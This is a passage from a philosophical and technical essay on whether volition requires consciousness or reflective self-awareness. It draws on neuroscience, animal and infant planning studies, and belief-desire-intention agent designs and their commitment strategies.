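Anarchic hand syndrome, also called alien hand syndrome, follows damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes or to the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. According to Bayne, doctors have described the hand that lifted the hot tea, hands that grasp doorknobs the patient doesn't want to turn, and one that took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving. Patients often hold the anarchic hand back with the other, or sit on it.

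These patients lack agentive awareness of the movements. They can see what the hand is doing and work out what it is about to do, but only as they could with somebody else's hand. One complained that the hand "will not do what I want it to do". Their reflective self-awareness seems intact, because they can judge that drinking scalding tea is a bad idea and try to stop the hand from lifting the cup. We know about their experience mainly from what they say and how they restrain the hand, so it is hard to be sure exactly what they feel.

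The syndrome is good evidence that a complex, purposeful movement can happen without agentive awareness, but such a movement may not involve pursuing a goal. Objects such as cups and forks seem to trigger the movements, whatever the patient intends or believes. Bayne knows of no evidence that a warning or a reward would stop the hand, whereas most people would not touch a doughnut if they heard it was poisoned. He concludes that these movements are not volitional at all.

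The hand must adjust its path and grip to reach the cup, which could count as volition in a broader sense. But volition in the psychologists' sense also includes waiting for an opportunity, trying another method and resuming after an interruption. If someone moved the cup to another room and the hand tugged the patient towards the door, we would have much better evidence that the hand was pursuing a goal. It would still be unclear whether the goal belonged to the patient, who was trying to stop the hand.

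### What a clearer case would need

To show that someone is pursuing a goal without knowing it, researchers would need to give people a goal that they had no other reason to pursue. In the word-search experiments, the task already gave everyone a reason to look for words, so priming them with achievement words could only make them try harder. Suppose a subliminal prime instead led people to abandon their own puzzle and help a stranger find lost keys. If they tried a different way of helping when the first failed, it would be reasonable to say that they had the goal of helping.

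It would still be hard to show that the participants didn't know about the goal. If the experimenter asked them after they had finished, they might have forgotten what they were trying to do, or have made up an explanation from their own behaviour. Asking them during the search might make them aware of the goal. One solution would be to interrupt different people at different times, since those interrupted early would have had less time to forget or to invent a reason.

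The most plausible everyday cases last much longer than an experiment. Suppose Nora says, and believes, that she runs only for her health. Yet she enters only races that her sister will watch, and she stops running when her sister moves abroad. Her friends might conclude that she had been trying to impress her sister. If they are right, Nora knew that she was running and knew one of her goals in doing it, but not the goal that best explains when she ran. But she might instead have enjoyed her sister's company, in which case she should have been just as happy to watch a race with her sister as to run one in front of her.

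## Does volition require reflective self-awareness?

Nora may run to impress her sister without realising that this is her motive, but she still knows that she is running. Some philosophers think an act of will has to be conscious in this way. Others give a large role to reflective self-awareness, the capacity to think about and assess one's own desires. A person could know what she is doing without having that capacity, so showing that volition requires consciousness would not show that it requires reflective self-awareness.

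### Must an act of will be conscious?

Bayne's claim that volitions are essentially conscious concerns volitions in the philosophers' sense, the momentary states that start and guide an action. He argues from three premises:

- Volitions belong to the agent as a whole, and not just to some part of the agent's mind or brain.
- Whatever belongs to the agent as a whole must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency", which brings together a person's judgements, intentions and desires.
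- Only conscious states can contribute to it.

He concludes that unconscious volitions are impossible.

A walk on a beach illustrates the first premise. The walker decides to go along the beach, but some part of the walker's brain calculates how to get around the boulders. Bayne thinks it self-evident that volitions are like the decision, so he excludes the movements of an anarchic hand. A critic could object that he has defined "volition" so narrowly that the exception no longer counts, but the narrower meaning is reasonable here because we want to know what Nora can will without being conscious of it, and parts of her brain obviously do many things without her noticing.

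Ian Phillips proposed the second premise as a way to tell a person's own states from the states of their parts. Philosophers sometimes say that a person's own states are the conscious ones, but Bayne can't make the distinction that way without assuming his conclusion.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Bayne supports it with evidence about perception. Things people have not consciously seen can speed up or slow down their thinking but do not seem to be available for reasoning. In *Consciousness and its function*, Rosenthal (2008) discusses an experiment by Larry Jacoby that illustrates this. Participants were shown a word such as "reason", then had to complete "rea–" with any *other* word. They mostly succeeded if they had seen the first word consciously, but if it had appeared too briefly for that, they tended to write the word they were supposed to avoid.

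Rosenthal points out that these participants thought they had not seen a word, so they were following the instruction as they understood it. The experiment varied whether they consciously saw the word, so it provides little evidence about whether their volition to write something was conscious. Bayne's premise has the same problem. A perception brings in information that the rest of the mind doesn't have yet, so it may have to become conscious to be widely used. An intention has already formed from the person's beliefs and desires, so it may be widely used without becoming conscious.

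Bayne also describes a father who normally drops his son off at kindergarten but today has to take him to work. The father is preoccupied, and he parks the car and leaves the boy asleep in the back. He knew what he was doing as he parked, but his intention to look after his son didn't produce a conscious thought when he needed one. Bayne takes this as a sign that consciousness makes intentions available to the agent. But the father's intention was both unconscious and inactive. To support the premise, we would need an intention that was actively guiding him but failed to connect with his other beliefs because it was unconscious.

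### Can desires sort themselves out?

Rosenthal thinks coordination among mental states doesn't depend on consciousness. A thought about a favourite food can cause a desire to eat some, which can cause thoughts about where to get it. These states affect one another because of what they are about, and he argues that they would do so whether or not the person was conscious of them. Even when desires conflict, nothing has to supervise them, because the desire with stronger connections to the person's other beliefs and desires can prevail.

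In Nora's case, her wish to stay in might be connected only to the comfort of the sofa, while her wish to run is connected to the race, her friend waiting at the corner and the dinner she has arranged for afterwards. She could end up running without ever comparing the two wishes. If people usually settle such conflicts this way, unconscious states can contribute to central coordination and the third premise is false.

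The evidence that people do this is weaker than the theory. Rosenthal cites Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who reported in 2006 that people made better complex consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 399 participants and found no such advantage. Rosenthal also takes Libet's readiness potential to be a volition that becomes conscious only after it has begun to work. Mele has used the idea of unconscious volitions to defend free will, since an action could then start from a person's own will before the person was aware of it. But the readiness potential may not be a volition, so Libet's experiment doesn't establish that any volitions are unconscious.

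### Absent-minded and expert actions

Everyday life offers more familiar counterexamples. People pace around a room while thinking about something else, doodle during phone calls and tap their fingers on desks. The philosopher Kent Bach called these minimal actions. Bayne accepts that they belong to the agent, because someone who is pacing would stop if they noticed a venomous snake in the corner. But he thinks they are conscious too, since the person pacing is faintly aware of it, at the edge of attention.

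Bayne says something similar about experts, who sometimes seem to perform best when they don't think about what they are doing. A beginner at the piano has to attend to each finger, while an experienced pianist attends to the phrase. On his view, the experienced pianist's volitions are as conscious as the beginner's but cover larger units of action, and the individual finger movements are no longer volitions. A long-distance truck driver who suddenly "comes to" and can't remember the last few miles may have been aware of driving and then forgotten it.

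That last reply is hard to test, because a driver who was never aware of those miles and one who immediately forgot them would give the same report. Ian Waterman's case is more difficult for Bayne. Mylopoulos reports in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* that a virus left Waterman without touch or any sense of his body's position from the neck down, and that he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs. In one study, he retold the plot of a cartoon while blindfolded. After twenty seconds and fourteen gestures, he remarked that he was starting to use his hands.

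Waterman had apparently been unaware of the earlier gestures, since he is unlikely to have forgotten them within twenty seconds. Bayne could answer that they were only parts of a larger action, telling the story, of which Waterman was well aware. This fits what Bayne says about pianists. But if we can always treat an unnoticed movement as part of a noticed action, it is hard to imagine what would count as an unconscious volition.

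Mylopoulos's explanation requires less consciousness. When people form an intention to do something now, they automatically form the thought that they are doing it, because in their experience the action nearly always follows. This thought makes them aware of acting, though they are rarely conscious of the thought itself. In experiments like Libet's, people have reported being aware that they were moving about 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which suggests that the awareness comes from the intention rather than from feeling the limb move. Mylopoulos distinguishes the minimal awareness people have while brushing their teeth from the "reflective" awareness they have while carefully pouring from a heavy bottle. But even the person pouring is thinking only about what they are doing, and need not consider whether it is worth doing.

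### Is the will ever conscious?

Peter Carruthers has argued that people never consciously decide to do anything. A post on the Oxford University Press blog explains the theory of the mind behind this kind of argument. Conscious thoughts take place in working memory, which makes them available for reasoning, planning and speech. But working memory holds only sensory material, such as images, sounds and inner speech. Goals and decisions are not sensory, so working memory cannot hold them.

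Suppose Nora says to herself, "I'll run tonight." She is conscious of the words, but they can lead her to run only if she also takes them to express a decision and wants to do what she has decided. In Carruthers's view, that further processing is unconscious, so whatever settles whether she runs is unconscious too.

Shepherd (2013), in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers fails to establish that conscious deciding is an illusion. One possible reply to Carruthers draws on Mele's view that deciding is a mental act of assenting to a plan, which is different from saying "I will" in inner speech. If Mele is right, finding no decision in inner speech would not prove that the decision was unconscious. But it is hard to check whether people are conscious of assenting, since they can report it only through words and images.

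If Carruthers is right, Bayne's premises imply that nobody ever decides anything. Decisions would never be conscious, so they could never contribute to central coordination, and they would not belong to the agent. It would be more sensible to give up the third premise than to accept this.

### How little Bayne's conclusion requires

Even if Bayne is right, his conclusion is only that there is something it is like to have a volition. Someone who paces while worrying about a tax return meets this condition without thinking about the pacing. The conclusion also doesn't apply to most of Nora's winter, because he doesn't require a standing intention, such as her intention to run in April, to be conscious.

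On Rosenthal's theory of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought that they are in that state. If this theory were true and volitions had to be conscious, nobody could perform an act of will without having a thought about their own mind, which is a kind of self-awareness.

Neither philosopher accepts both halves of that argument. Rosenthal denies that volitions have to be conscious. Bayne thinks it is far from obvious that being conscious of a state involves a second state directed at it. As he notes, borrowing a comparison from Ernest Sosa, people smile their smiles, but this doesn't mean that each smile comes with something else directed at it. Even if volition did require such further thoughts, they would fall well short of reflection. Rosenthal holds that they are seldom conscious and that their content is only that one is in a certain state.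 The thought "I am trying to open this door," for example, contains no opinion about whether to open it.

### Frankfurt's wanton

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt gave reflection a more important role through the idea of "second-order volitions", which are a person's desires about which of their desires should move them to act.

Course notes from Pomona College explain the definition with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand the patients, but doesn't want to take it. This is a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire, but not a second-order volition, because the doctor doesn't want the craving to lead to action.

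Frankfurt then compared two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The other addict also craves the drug, and may have other desires that conflict with the craving, but never considers which of them he wants to act on. Frankfurt called this kind of agent a wanton. He thought that all non-human animals, all young children, and some adults are wantons.

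A wanton can still be very good at getting what it wants. Suppose the second addict saves money for a week, crosses the city, waits an hour for a dealer who doesn't come, and then finds another one. He has chosen a goal, planned, waited, and tried a different method when the first failed. This is volition in the psychologists' sense, even though he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt would not have disagreed, since he wrote that other species share desires, motives and choices with humans, and that some "even appear to engage in deliberation". He introduced second-order volitions to explain what makes someone a person, and then used them to explain free will. The philosopher Greenspan makes a similar distinction when discussing people with a strong tendency to impulsive aggression, who may have freedom of action but not free will.

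Reflection makes some new goals possible. The unwilling addict can try to weaken his craving, whereas the wanton has no reason to try unless the craving interferes with something else he wants. But thinking about a desire doesn't always make a person freer. Suppose Nora wishes she didn't want to win races because her parents taught her that being competitive is vulgar. She might be freer if she ignored that wish and raced. A further question in the Pomona College notes is why we should stop at the second order, since Nora could have a third-order desire not to care so much about what her parents taught her. This is a problem for Frankfurt's account of freedom, but it doesn't affect the point about volition.

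### Korsgaard and the need for reasons

Christine Korsgaard thinks that reflection changes what it takes to act. Suppose Nora wants to stay on the sofa. If she notices this desire and steps back from it, it no longer simply moves her, and she has to ask whether it gives her a reason to stay. According to Korsgaard, a self-conscious agent needs reasons for acting that she can endorse on reflection.

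Thomas Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything when it could just watch what the rest of the person does. For action, part of the answer is that a person who only watches is still doing something. While Nora observes her desire to stay on the sofa, she is staying on the sofa. This explains why she needs to decide once she has asked herself whether to act on the desire, but not why she would have to ask in order to act.

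Korsgaard requires rational agents to endorse their reasons, but she allows that other agents can act without doing so. As Kohler (2021) explains, she counts animals as agents too. In her view, the purpose of action is to unify the agent, which she calls self-constitution. A rational agent can be aware of this purpose and choose the principles it acts on. An animal acts for the same purpose but need not be aware of it.

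A defender of Korsgaard might say that this still makes reflection essential to *human* volition. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, takes a similar position but adds that people don't constantly examine their beliefs and intentions. They do so when something goes wrong or someone challenges them, and it matters that they are able to. If a friend asks Nora why she is spending her evenings running, she can defend the decision or change her mind. That ability is a good reason to hold her responsible for the decision, but it can't explain why she goes running on the many evenings when she doesn't use it.

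People may also misjudge the reasons they endorse. Robinson-Green argues against Korsgaard that much of what people find by introspection is made up, and that we learn more about the self from dispositions to behave, which animals also have. Robinson-Green may underrate reflection, since Nora could reflect on her dispositions and conclude from them that she has been running for her sister's sake.

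Korsgaard's argument also suggests that reflection can make volition harder. A dog that wants to chase a ball doesn't doubt whether the ball is worth chasing. Nora can reconsider the marathon every evening, and she needs volition partly to stop herself from doing so.

### Planning in animals and young children

Frankfurt's wanton addict, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, is imaginary, so the example can show only that volition without reflection is conceivable. Frankfurt's real examples of wantons were animals and young children. If they plan ahead but can't assess their own desires, volition doesn't require reflective self-awareness.

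In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published experiments with western scrub-jays, birds that store food. The jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts, and the jays stored more in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, one compartment had always provided peanuts and the other dog kibble. The jays tended to store each food where it was usually missing.

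The jays might have followed a simple rule, such as storing food in places they associate with hunger, instead of thinking about the next morning. That rule doesn't explain the second experiment, because the jays had breakfast in both compartments. A preference for spreading each kind of food around might explain it. Either way, the results provide no evidence that the birds thought about their own desires.

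Apes have prepared for the future in a way that looks more like pursuing a goal. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let the apes choose from several tools, and sent them to another room for an hour. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back. One bonobo and one orangutan also did this when they had to wait overnight. Keeping the tool and returning with it is close to what psychologists mean by holding on to an intention until there is an opportunity to act on it, even if the apes carried the tool because they had learned to associate it with food.

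It is harder to show that these animals can't reflect. Robert Hampton reported in 2001 that rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test for a smaller but certain reward, and that they did better on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. They may have been judging their own memories, or a weak memory may have made them hesitate without their judging it. Even if they were judging their memories, that requires much less self-reflection than asking whether their desires are worth acting on.

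Human infants are a clearer case, because we know roughly what they can't do yet. Peter Willatts found in 1999 that eight-month-old babies would deliberately pull a cloth towards them to get a toy resting on its far end. Children usually don't recognise themselves in a mirror until the second half of their second year, and even then they are only recognising their bodies. Eight-month-olds can hardly be assessing their desires, but they do seem able to use one action as a means to another.

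Longer plans develop later. In a 2011 study by Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues, children saw a locked puzzle box and then chose from several objects, one of which would open it. Three- and four-year-olds could choose correctly when the box was in front of them, but only the four-year-olds reliably did so after a fifteen-minute delay in another room. At about four, children also get much better at understanding that people can have false beliefs, so perhaps thinking about minds helps them prepare for later. But their memory also improves at that age, and remembering the shape of a keyhole doesn't require reflecting on one's own desires. The infants' behavior is good evidence that simple volition doesn't need reflection, but the results from older children leave open whether reflection helps with longer plans.

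### Does choosing a goal need self-awareness?

Motivation might require reflective self-awareness even if volition does not. According to this "asymmetry thesis", an agent has to be self-aware to set a goal but not to carry it out. The argument is that an agent cannot judge whether a goal is desirable without knowing what it wants, or whether the goal is feasible without knowing what it can do. Execution, on this view, is more mechanical, and the agent takes the goal as given.

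The argument depends on an ambiguity in "knowing what one wants". A person who chooses soup over salad has to want the soup more, but can do so by thinking about soup and salad, without the further thought "I am someone who prefers soup". Rousse makes a similar point about belief, following Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle. If someone asks whether you believe the food truck is closed, you normally look at the truck rather than search your mind for a belief. In the same way, people usually judge how desirable a goal is by thinking about its consequences. Nora uses her values to assess the marathon without having to assess the values too.

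A hungry dog that nudges its owner towards the cupboard seems to have set itself a goal. A defender of the asymmetry thesis can say that the dog has a basic kind of self-awareness, because it is aware of being hungry. But feeling hungry isn't the same as thinking about one's hunger. If the feeling is enough, then on this thesis motivation requires only phenomenal consciousness, and Bayne thinks volitions require that too, so the asymmetry would disappear.

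The argument about feasibility has the same weakness, because agents can keep track of their abilities without thinking about them. The psychologist Karen Adolph followed infants as they learned to crawl and then walk, and tested them on adjustable slopes with an experimenter ready to catch them. New crawlers plunged down slopes that were far too steep. After some weeks of practice, they tried the slopes they could manage and avoided the others. When the same infants began to walk, they again attempted impossible slopes and had to relearn which ones they could manage.

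The experienced crawlers could judge well which slopes they could manage, and their judgments depended on their own skill as well as the slope. Yet they don't seem to have had a general idea of their own abilities that they could consult. If they had, they might have worked out that they were still unsteady on their feet. Knowing which slopes to avoid while crawling was enough to guide their choices until they started to walk.

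Some choices do require people to think about themselves. Nora's doubt that she would keep up Portuguese lessons, for example, was a belief about her own character. Predicting one's own desires can be just as important. In 2006 Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave preschool children pretzels, which made them thirsty, and asked whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Children who hadn't eaten pretzels mostly chose pretzels, but the thirsty ones mostly chose water. They could choose, but they didn't consider that their thirst would pass. Adults who shop for groceries while hungry make much the same mistake, and we still regard their purchases as choices.

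Carrying out a goal sometimes takes more self-awareness than choosing it. Someone can choose to be asleep by eleven simply because sleep is pleasant. But if she also decides to leave her phone in the kitchen at ten, because she knows she will want to keep scrolling once she is in bed, she has to think about a desire she doesn't have yet and treat it as a threat to her goal. In the Rubicon model this is volition rather than motivation, even if one could describe it as choosing a second goal, because she is working out how to get what she already wants from the evening.

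## How have designers separated goal choice from goal pursuit in artificial agents?

Decades before language-model agents existed, programmers were writing software that chose a goal and kept pursuing it. The best-known design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, implements Bratman's theory of intention.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain the belief-desire-intention design with OASIS, an air-traffic program then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS had to put arriving aircraft in order and give each one a landing time, but the wind could change while it was still calculating. In classical decision theory, an agent should choose again whenever circumstances change, but recalculating takes time, and the wind may change again before the program has finished. A conventional computer program runs to the end once started, so it may keep following a plan that has stopped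 working. Rao and Georgeff concluded that the program needs to store its latest choice and reconsider it only occasionally.

The stored choice is the program's intention. The program's beliefs are its information about the world, which can be as simple as a database, and its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. Rao and Georgeff call desires the "motivational" part of the system and intentions the "deliberative" part. In this report's terms, choosing among the desires is motivation, and keeping and carrying out the resulting intention is volition. In their teaching slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) make nearly the same distinction between "deliberation", which is deciding what to achieve, and "means-ends reasoning", which is deciding how to achieve it.

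### One cycle of a BDI agent

Suppose a hospital robot intends to take blood samples to the laboratory by noon, and the pharmacy asks it to collect a parcel. A BDI program repeats a cycle like this one many times during the trip:

1. It updates its beliefs. The pharmacy has a parcel, and the robot is on the second floor.
2. It generates options, such as going to the pharmacy now or going there after the laboratory.
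3. It filters the options against its current intentions. Going now would make the samples late, so it rules that out without working out how much the parcel matters.
4. It commits to one of the remaining options by adding it to its intentions.
5. It plans. In practical systems this often means looking up a plan that programmers have written in advance. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it can work, and the actions or subgoals it consists of.
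6. It acts, usually by taking a single step.
7. It reconsiders, dropping any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes it can't fulfil.

If the lift is out of order, the robot can look for another plan for reaching the ground floor, such as taking the ramp, without reconsidering whether to deliver the samples. Looking for a new way to pursue the same goal would count as volition in a person.

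In the Rubicon model, a person stops weighing goals after choosing one, whereas a BDI agent may consider new options in every cycle. The agent's earlier choices separate goal choice from goal pursuit by limiting which options it considers.

### When may an agent drop a goal?

The program also needs a rule for giving up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), proposed one by defining a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true, has the goal that it will be true later, and will not drop that goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives the definition in symbols. In a simpler notation, for an outcome p, it is:

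PERSISTENT-GOAL(p) ≡ BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(later p) ∧ before[BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p), ¬GOAL(later p)]

BEL means "believes", GOAL means "has the goal that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". "Later p" means that p is false now but will be true at some point. The "before" condition means that if the part after the comma ever comes true, the first part comes true earlier. Here the part after the comma is that the agent no longer has the goal, so the agent can lose the goal only after coming to believe that p is true or that it never will be.

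Cohen and Levesque called this commitment "fanatical", because the robot would go on delivering the samples even if the patient had gone home. They also defined a weaker version, which ties the goal to a reason, q. It adds a third condition for dropping the goal, BEL(¬q), which is met when the agent believes the reason no longer holds. If q is "the ward needs the results", the robot can stop when the ward cancels the test. The reason can also be another agent's intention. Cohen and Levesque's companion paper, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, uses this to give a preliminary account of commitments between agents.

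The definition bears on whether an intention is anything more than beliefs and desires. Cohen and Levesque build intention out of beliefs and goals, as Audi did, but they add a condition about how these change over time. An agent with the right beliefs and goals at noon is therefore not committed if it would drop the goal at one o'clock for no reason. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as a basic state that we can't reduce to beliefs and goals.

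Creel points out that an agent with a persistent goal need not be aware of the "before" condition, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. But in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that intends something always believes that it intends it. This belief is still much less than reflective self-awareness, because the agent doesn't have to assess the intention.

### Why persistence is not enough

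The computer scientist Munindar Singh found an odd consequence of Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel describes. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Suppose also that Singh never comes to believe this is impossible, and would never wrongly believe that Kohl was there. Singh must eventually drop the goal, but he can do so only if he believes that it is impossible or that Kohl has reached the top. He will therefore come to believe that Kohl has reached the top, and he will be right. So the theory implies that Kohl will climb Everest, even if neither man does anything to bring it about.

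Rao and Georgeff noticed a similar weakness in their own 1991 theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. A rule for when to drop a goal covers only part of volition, because an agent can keep a goal without doing anything to achieve it. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) propose adding the assumption that agents do not put off their goals forever. Under this assumption, a committed agent must eventually adopt a plan that it expects to work and start carrying it out, unless its goal becomes impossible.

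Singh also showed that an agent could not intend to do the same thing twice in a row. A woodcutter who has just swung an axe can't have the persistent goal of having swung it, because that is already true. Creel and colleagues answer that the woodcutter intends each swing to produce a different result, a deeper cut.

### Three kinds of commitment

In 1991, Rao and Georgeff described three strategies that differ in what makes an agent give up an intention to bring about p. In the table, ◇p means that p is true at some point, and "optional" means that this happens in at least one future open to the agent.

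| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes p | BEL(p) |
| Single-minded | it believes p, or no longer believes p is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) |
| Open-minded | it believes p, or no longer has p as a goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) |

If the laboratory closes for the day, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver the samples, while the single-minded and open-minded robots give up. If the laboratory is open but the ward no longer wants the results, only the open-minded robot gives up.

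Rao and Georgeff say that fanatical commitment, as Cohen and Levesque define it, corresponds to their single-minded strategy in an agent whose beliefs are true, but the two definitions treat doubt differently. Suppose a delivery robot hears a rumour that the laboratory it is heading for has closed, and is no longer sure whether it can deliver. A single-minded robot drops the intention because it no longer believes delivery is possible. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the robot carries on because it doesn't yet believe delivery is *impossible*.

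Designers can also mix strategies. An agent might be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so that it can change its goal but doesn't keep comparing ways to reach the same one. Rao and Georgeff did not think one strategy was right for every agent, and left the choice to the designer.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent's commitment also depends on how often it checks whether to give up. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation of a robot in an unpredictable environment. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the environment, as Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe in *Introducing the Tileworld*. In Kinny and Georgeff's version, the robot scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid as it moved. Bold agents finished their current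 plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rechecking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, since they stopped heading for holes that had disappeared and took advantage of new ones. The results also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

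To see why the rate of change matters, suppose a robot takes ten minutes to deliver a parcel, but on some trips the recipient leaves during the first five minutes. A bold robot always completes the trip, while a cautious one stops halfway and spends one minute checking whether the recipient is still there. If the recipient has gone, the cautious robot starts a new ten-minute trip from where it is.

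If recipients leave on half the trips, the bold robot makes six trips and three deliveries an hour. The cautious robot's trips take 6 minutes when the recipient has left and 11 when they haven't, an average of 8.5, so it makes about seven trips and 3.5 deliveries an hour.

| Trips on which the recipient leaves | Bold robot, deliveries per hour | Cautious robot, deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
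| 10% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Checking takes one minute on every trip and saves five minutes when the recipient has left, so it is worthwhile if the recipient has left on more than one trip in five. If checking took three minutes, it would be worthwhile only if the recipient had left on more than three trips in five.

If checking took no time, the robot should always check. Designers can get close to this by having a simple signal, such as a message from the recipient's phone, trigger reconsideration. Rao and Georgeff's case for limiting reconsideration assumes that an agent can detect important changes instantly in this way. Designers can also let the agent decide while running whether reconsidering is worth the time. Schut and Wooldridge found that such an agent did better than agents with a fixed policy.

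### An agent that never commits

Some agents have no intentions. At every step, they calculate the expected value of each available action and take the best one. They need something like beliefs and desires, but they don't store a choice.

An agent that keeps recalculating its best choice can still look committed. Suppose a robot has one parcel 9 metres to its left and an equally valuable one 10 metres to its right. After it moves 3 metres left, the parcels are 6 and 13 metres away, so the case for going left is stronger than it was at the start. The robot keeps going because each new calculation gives the same answer. Simari and Parsons, in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show that a BDI agent's intentions can be translated into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation, and that a policy can be translated back into intentions. We therefore can't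 always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has a separate state of commitment.

An agent like this has at most part of volition, in the sense used in this report. It starts and guides its own movements, but no earlier choice remains in force, so it has no earlier choice to protect. The sceptic about volition thinks people are also agents of this kind, which only ever weigh options, and the idea is coherent.

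A robot with accurate estimates and instant calculation would not need commitment, because it would choose its old plan again whenever that plan was still the best. Real robots have neither advantage. Suppose one parcel is 10 metres to a robot's left, another is 10 metres to its right, and its estimates of distance can be wrong by 2 metres. After moving one metre to the left, it is 9 metres from one parcel and 11 from the other, but it may estimate these distances as 11 and 9 and turn back. It could go back and forth like this for some time. A simple form of commitment, such as the rule "keep going unless the other parcel seems at least 5 metres closer", would prevent this.

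A defender of step-by-step maximising could reply that the robot should account for possible errors and the time it spends calculating. But working out whether a calculation is worth doing also takes time, so at some point the robot has to follow a rule without first working out whether to follow it. The defender can still say that a good designer would choose the rule by its expected value. Bratman would agree, since he judges habits of reconsidering by how well they serve people in the long run.

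### When commitment helps and when it harms

Commitment also helps agents work together. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and a "sequencer" that set the landing order. The sequencer kept to this order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next aircraft could arrive on time. If it had calculated a new order whenever the wind changed, many of the other agents would have had to replan, and pilots might have been told to slow down and then speed up.

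Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), give reasons like Bratman's for why people stick to goals. They add that commitment protects people from passing temptations, such as buying a takeaway on the way home after planning to cook. A program with fixed priorities needs this protection less. In BDI agents, commitment mainly saves time and makes plans dependable, whereas Nora also needs it to resist the temptation of the sofa.

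But a committed agent can miss something better. Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't let an agent drop a persistent goal for a more valuable one. Likewise, the Sydney sequencer would keep an order that still worked even if a change in the wind had made a much better one possible.

People have a similar weakness. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which participants worked towards a chosen goal while learning how the value of that goal and its alternatives changed. They increasingly ignored information about the alternatives, even when they should have switched, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. One explanation is that people compare their progress with a stored standard instead of comparing all their options. Foraging animals seem to do something similar, since they tend to leave a patch when it yields less than the average they have come to expect. A robot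 could use the same method with little computation, but it would not notice when a better alternative was available.

### Where do an artificial agent's goals come from?

In a typical BDI system, programmers or users supply the desires. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) criticises the standard design for also fixing intentions in advance, independently of beliefs, so that an agent can intend something it believes is impossible. The paper instead derives intentions from the agent's beliefs and a ranked list of options. For example, Alice's first choice for Saturday is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film. If she believes that John is away, she intends to visit her parents.

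Feasibility works here as a filter rather than a number multiplied by desirability, which makes the choice quick to compute. But if John is probably out and Alice simply doesn't believe he is away, she will still intend to visit him, while an agent using expectancy-value theory might go to her parents instead.

Something still has to produce Alice's list. Some robots generate their own goals, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward signals which actions to take. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of states of the world that an agent desires to achieve through its own action, so wishing for a sunny day doesn't count. The definition includes both desirability and feasibility, but feasibility here means only that the agent can bring the result about, not how likely it is to succeed.

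They also show how to extract goals from rewards. Leaving out one term that depends only on the action and another that depends only on the situation, they write:

reward = −(distance between the goal and the outcome of the action)²

Designers normally specify a goal and calculate a reward that is highest when the outcome matches it. Rolf and Asada's method instead uses the rewards in different situations to learn both the goal and which effects to compare with it. In one experiment, the reward depended only on how much things stood out visually. The system learned to treat objects as targets for reaching and to identify its own hand. Rolf and Asada call identifying the hand "self-detection", but it requires the system only to track the effects of its own actions.

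Once a robot can generate goals, it has to choose between them. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe three kinds of signal that researchers use. Novelty measures how different an observation is from earlier ones, and surprise measures how badly the robot predicted it. Competence signals measure how much the robot is improving at a particular goal. Suppose a robot compares its success rate over its last twenty attempts with the twenty before (the numbers are invented):

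| Candidate goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a ball | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Lift a table | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 50% | 50% | 0 |

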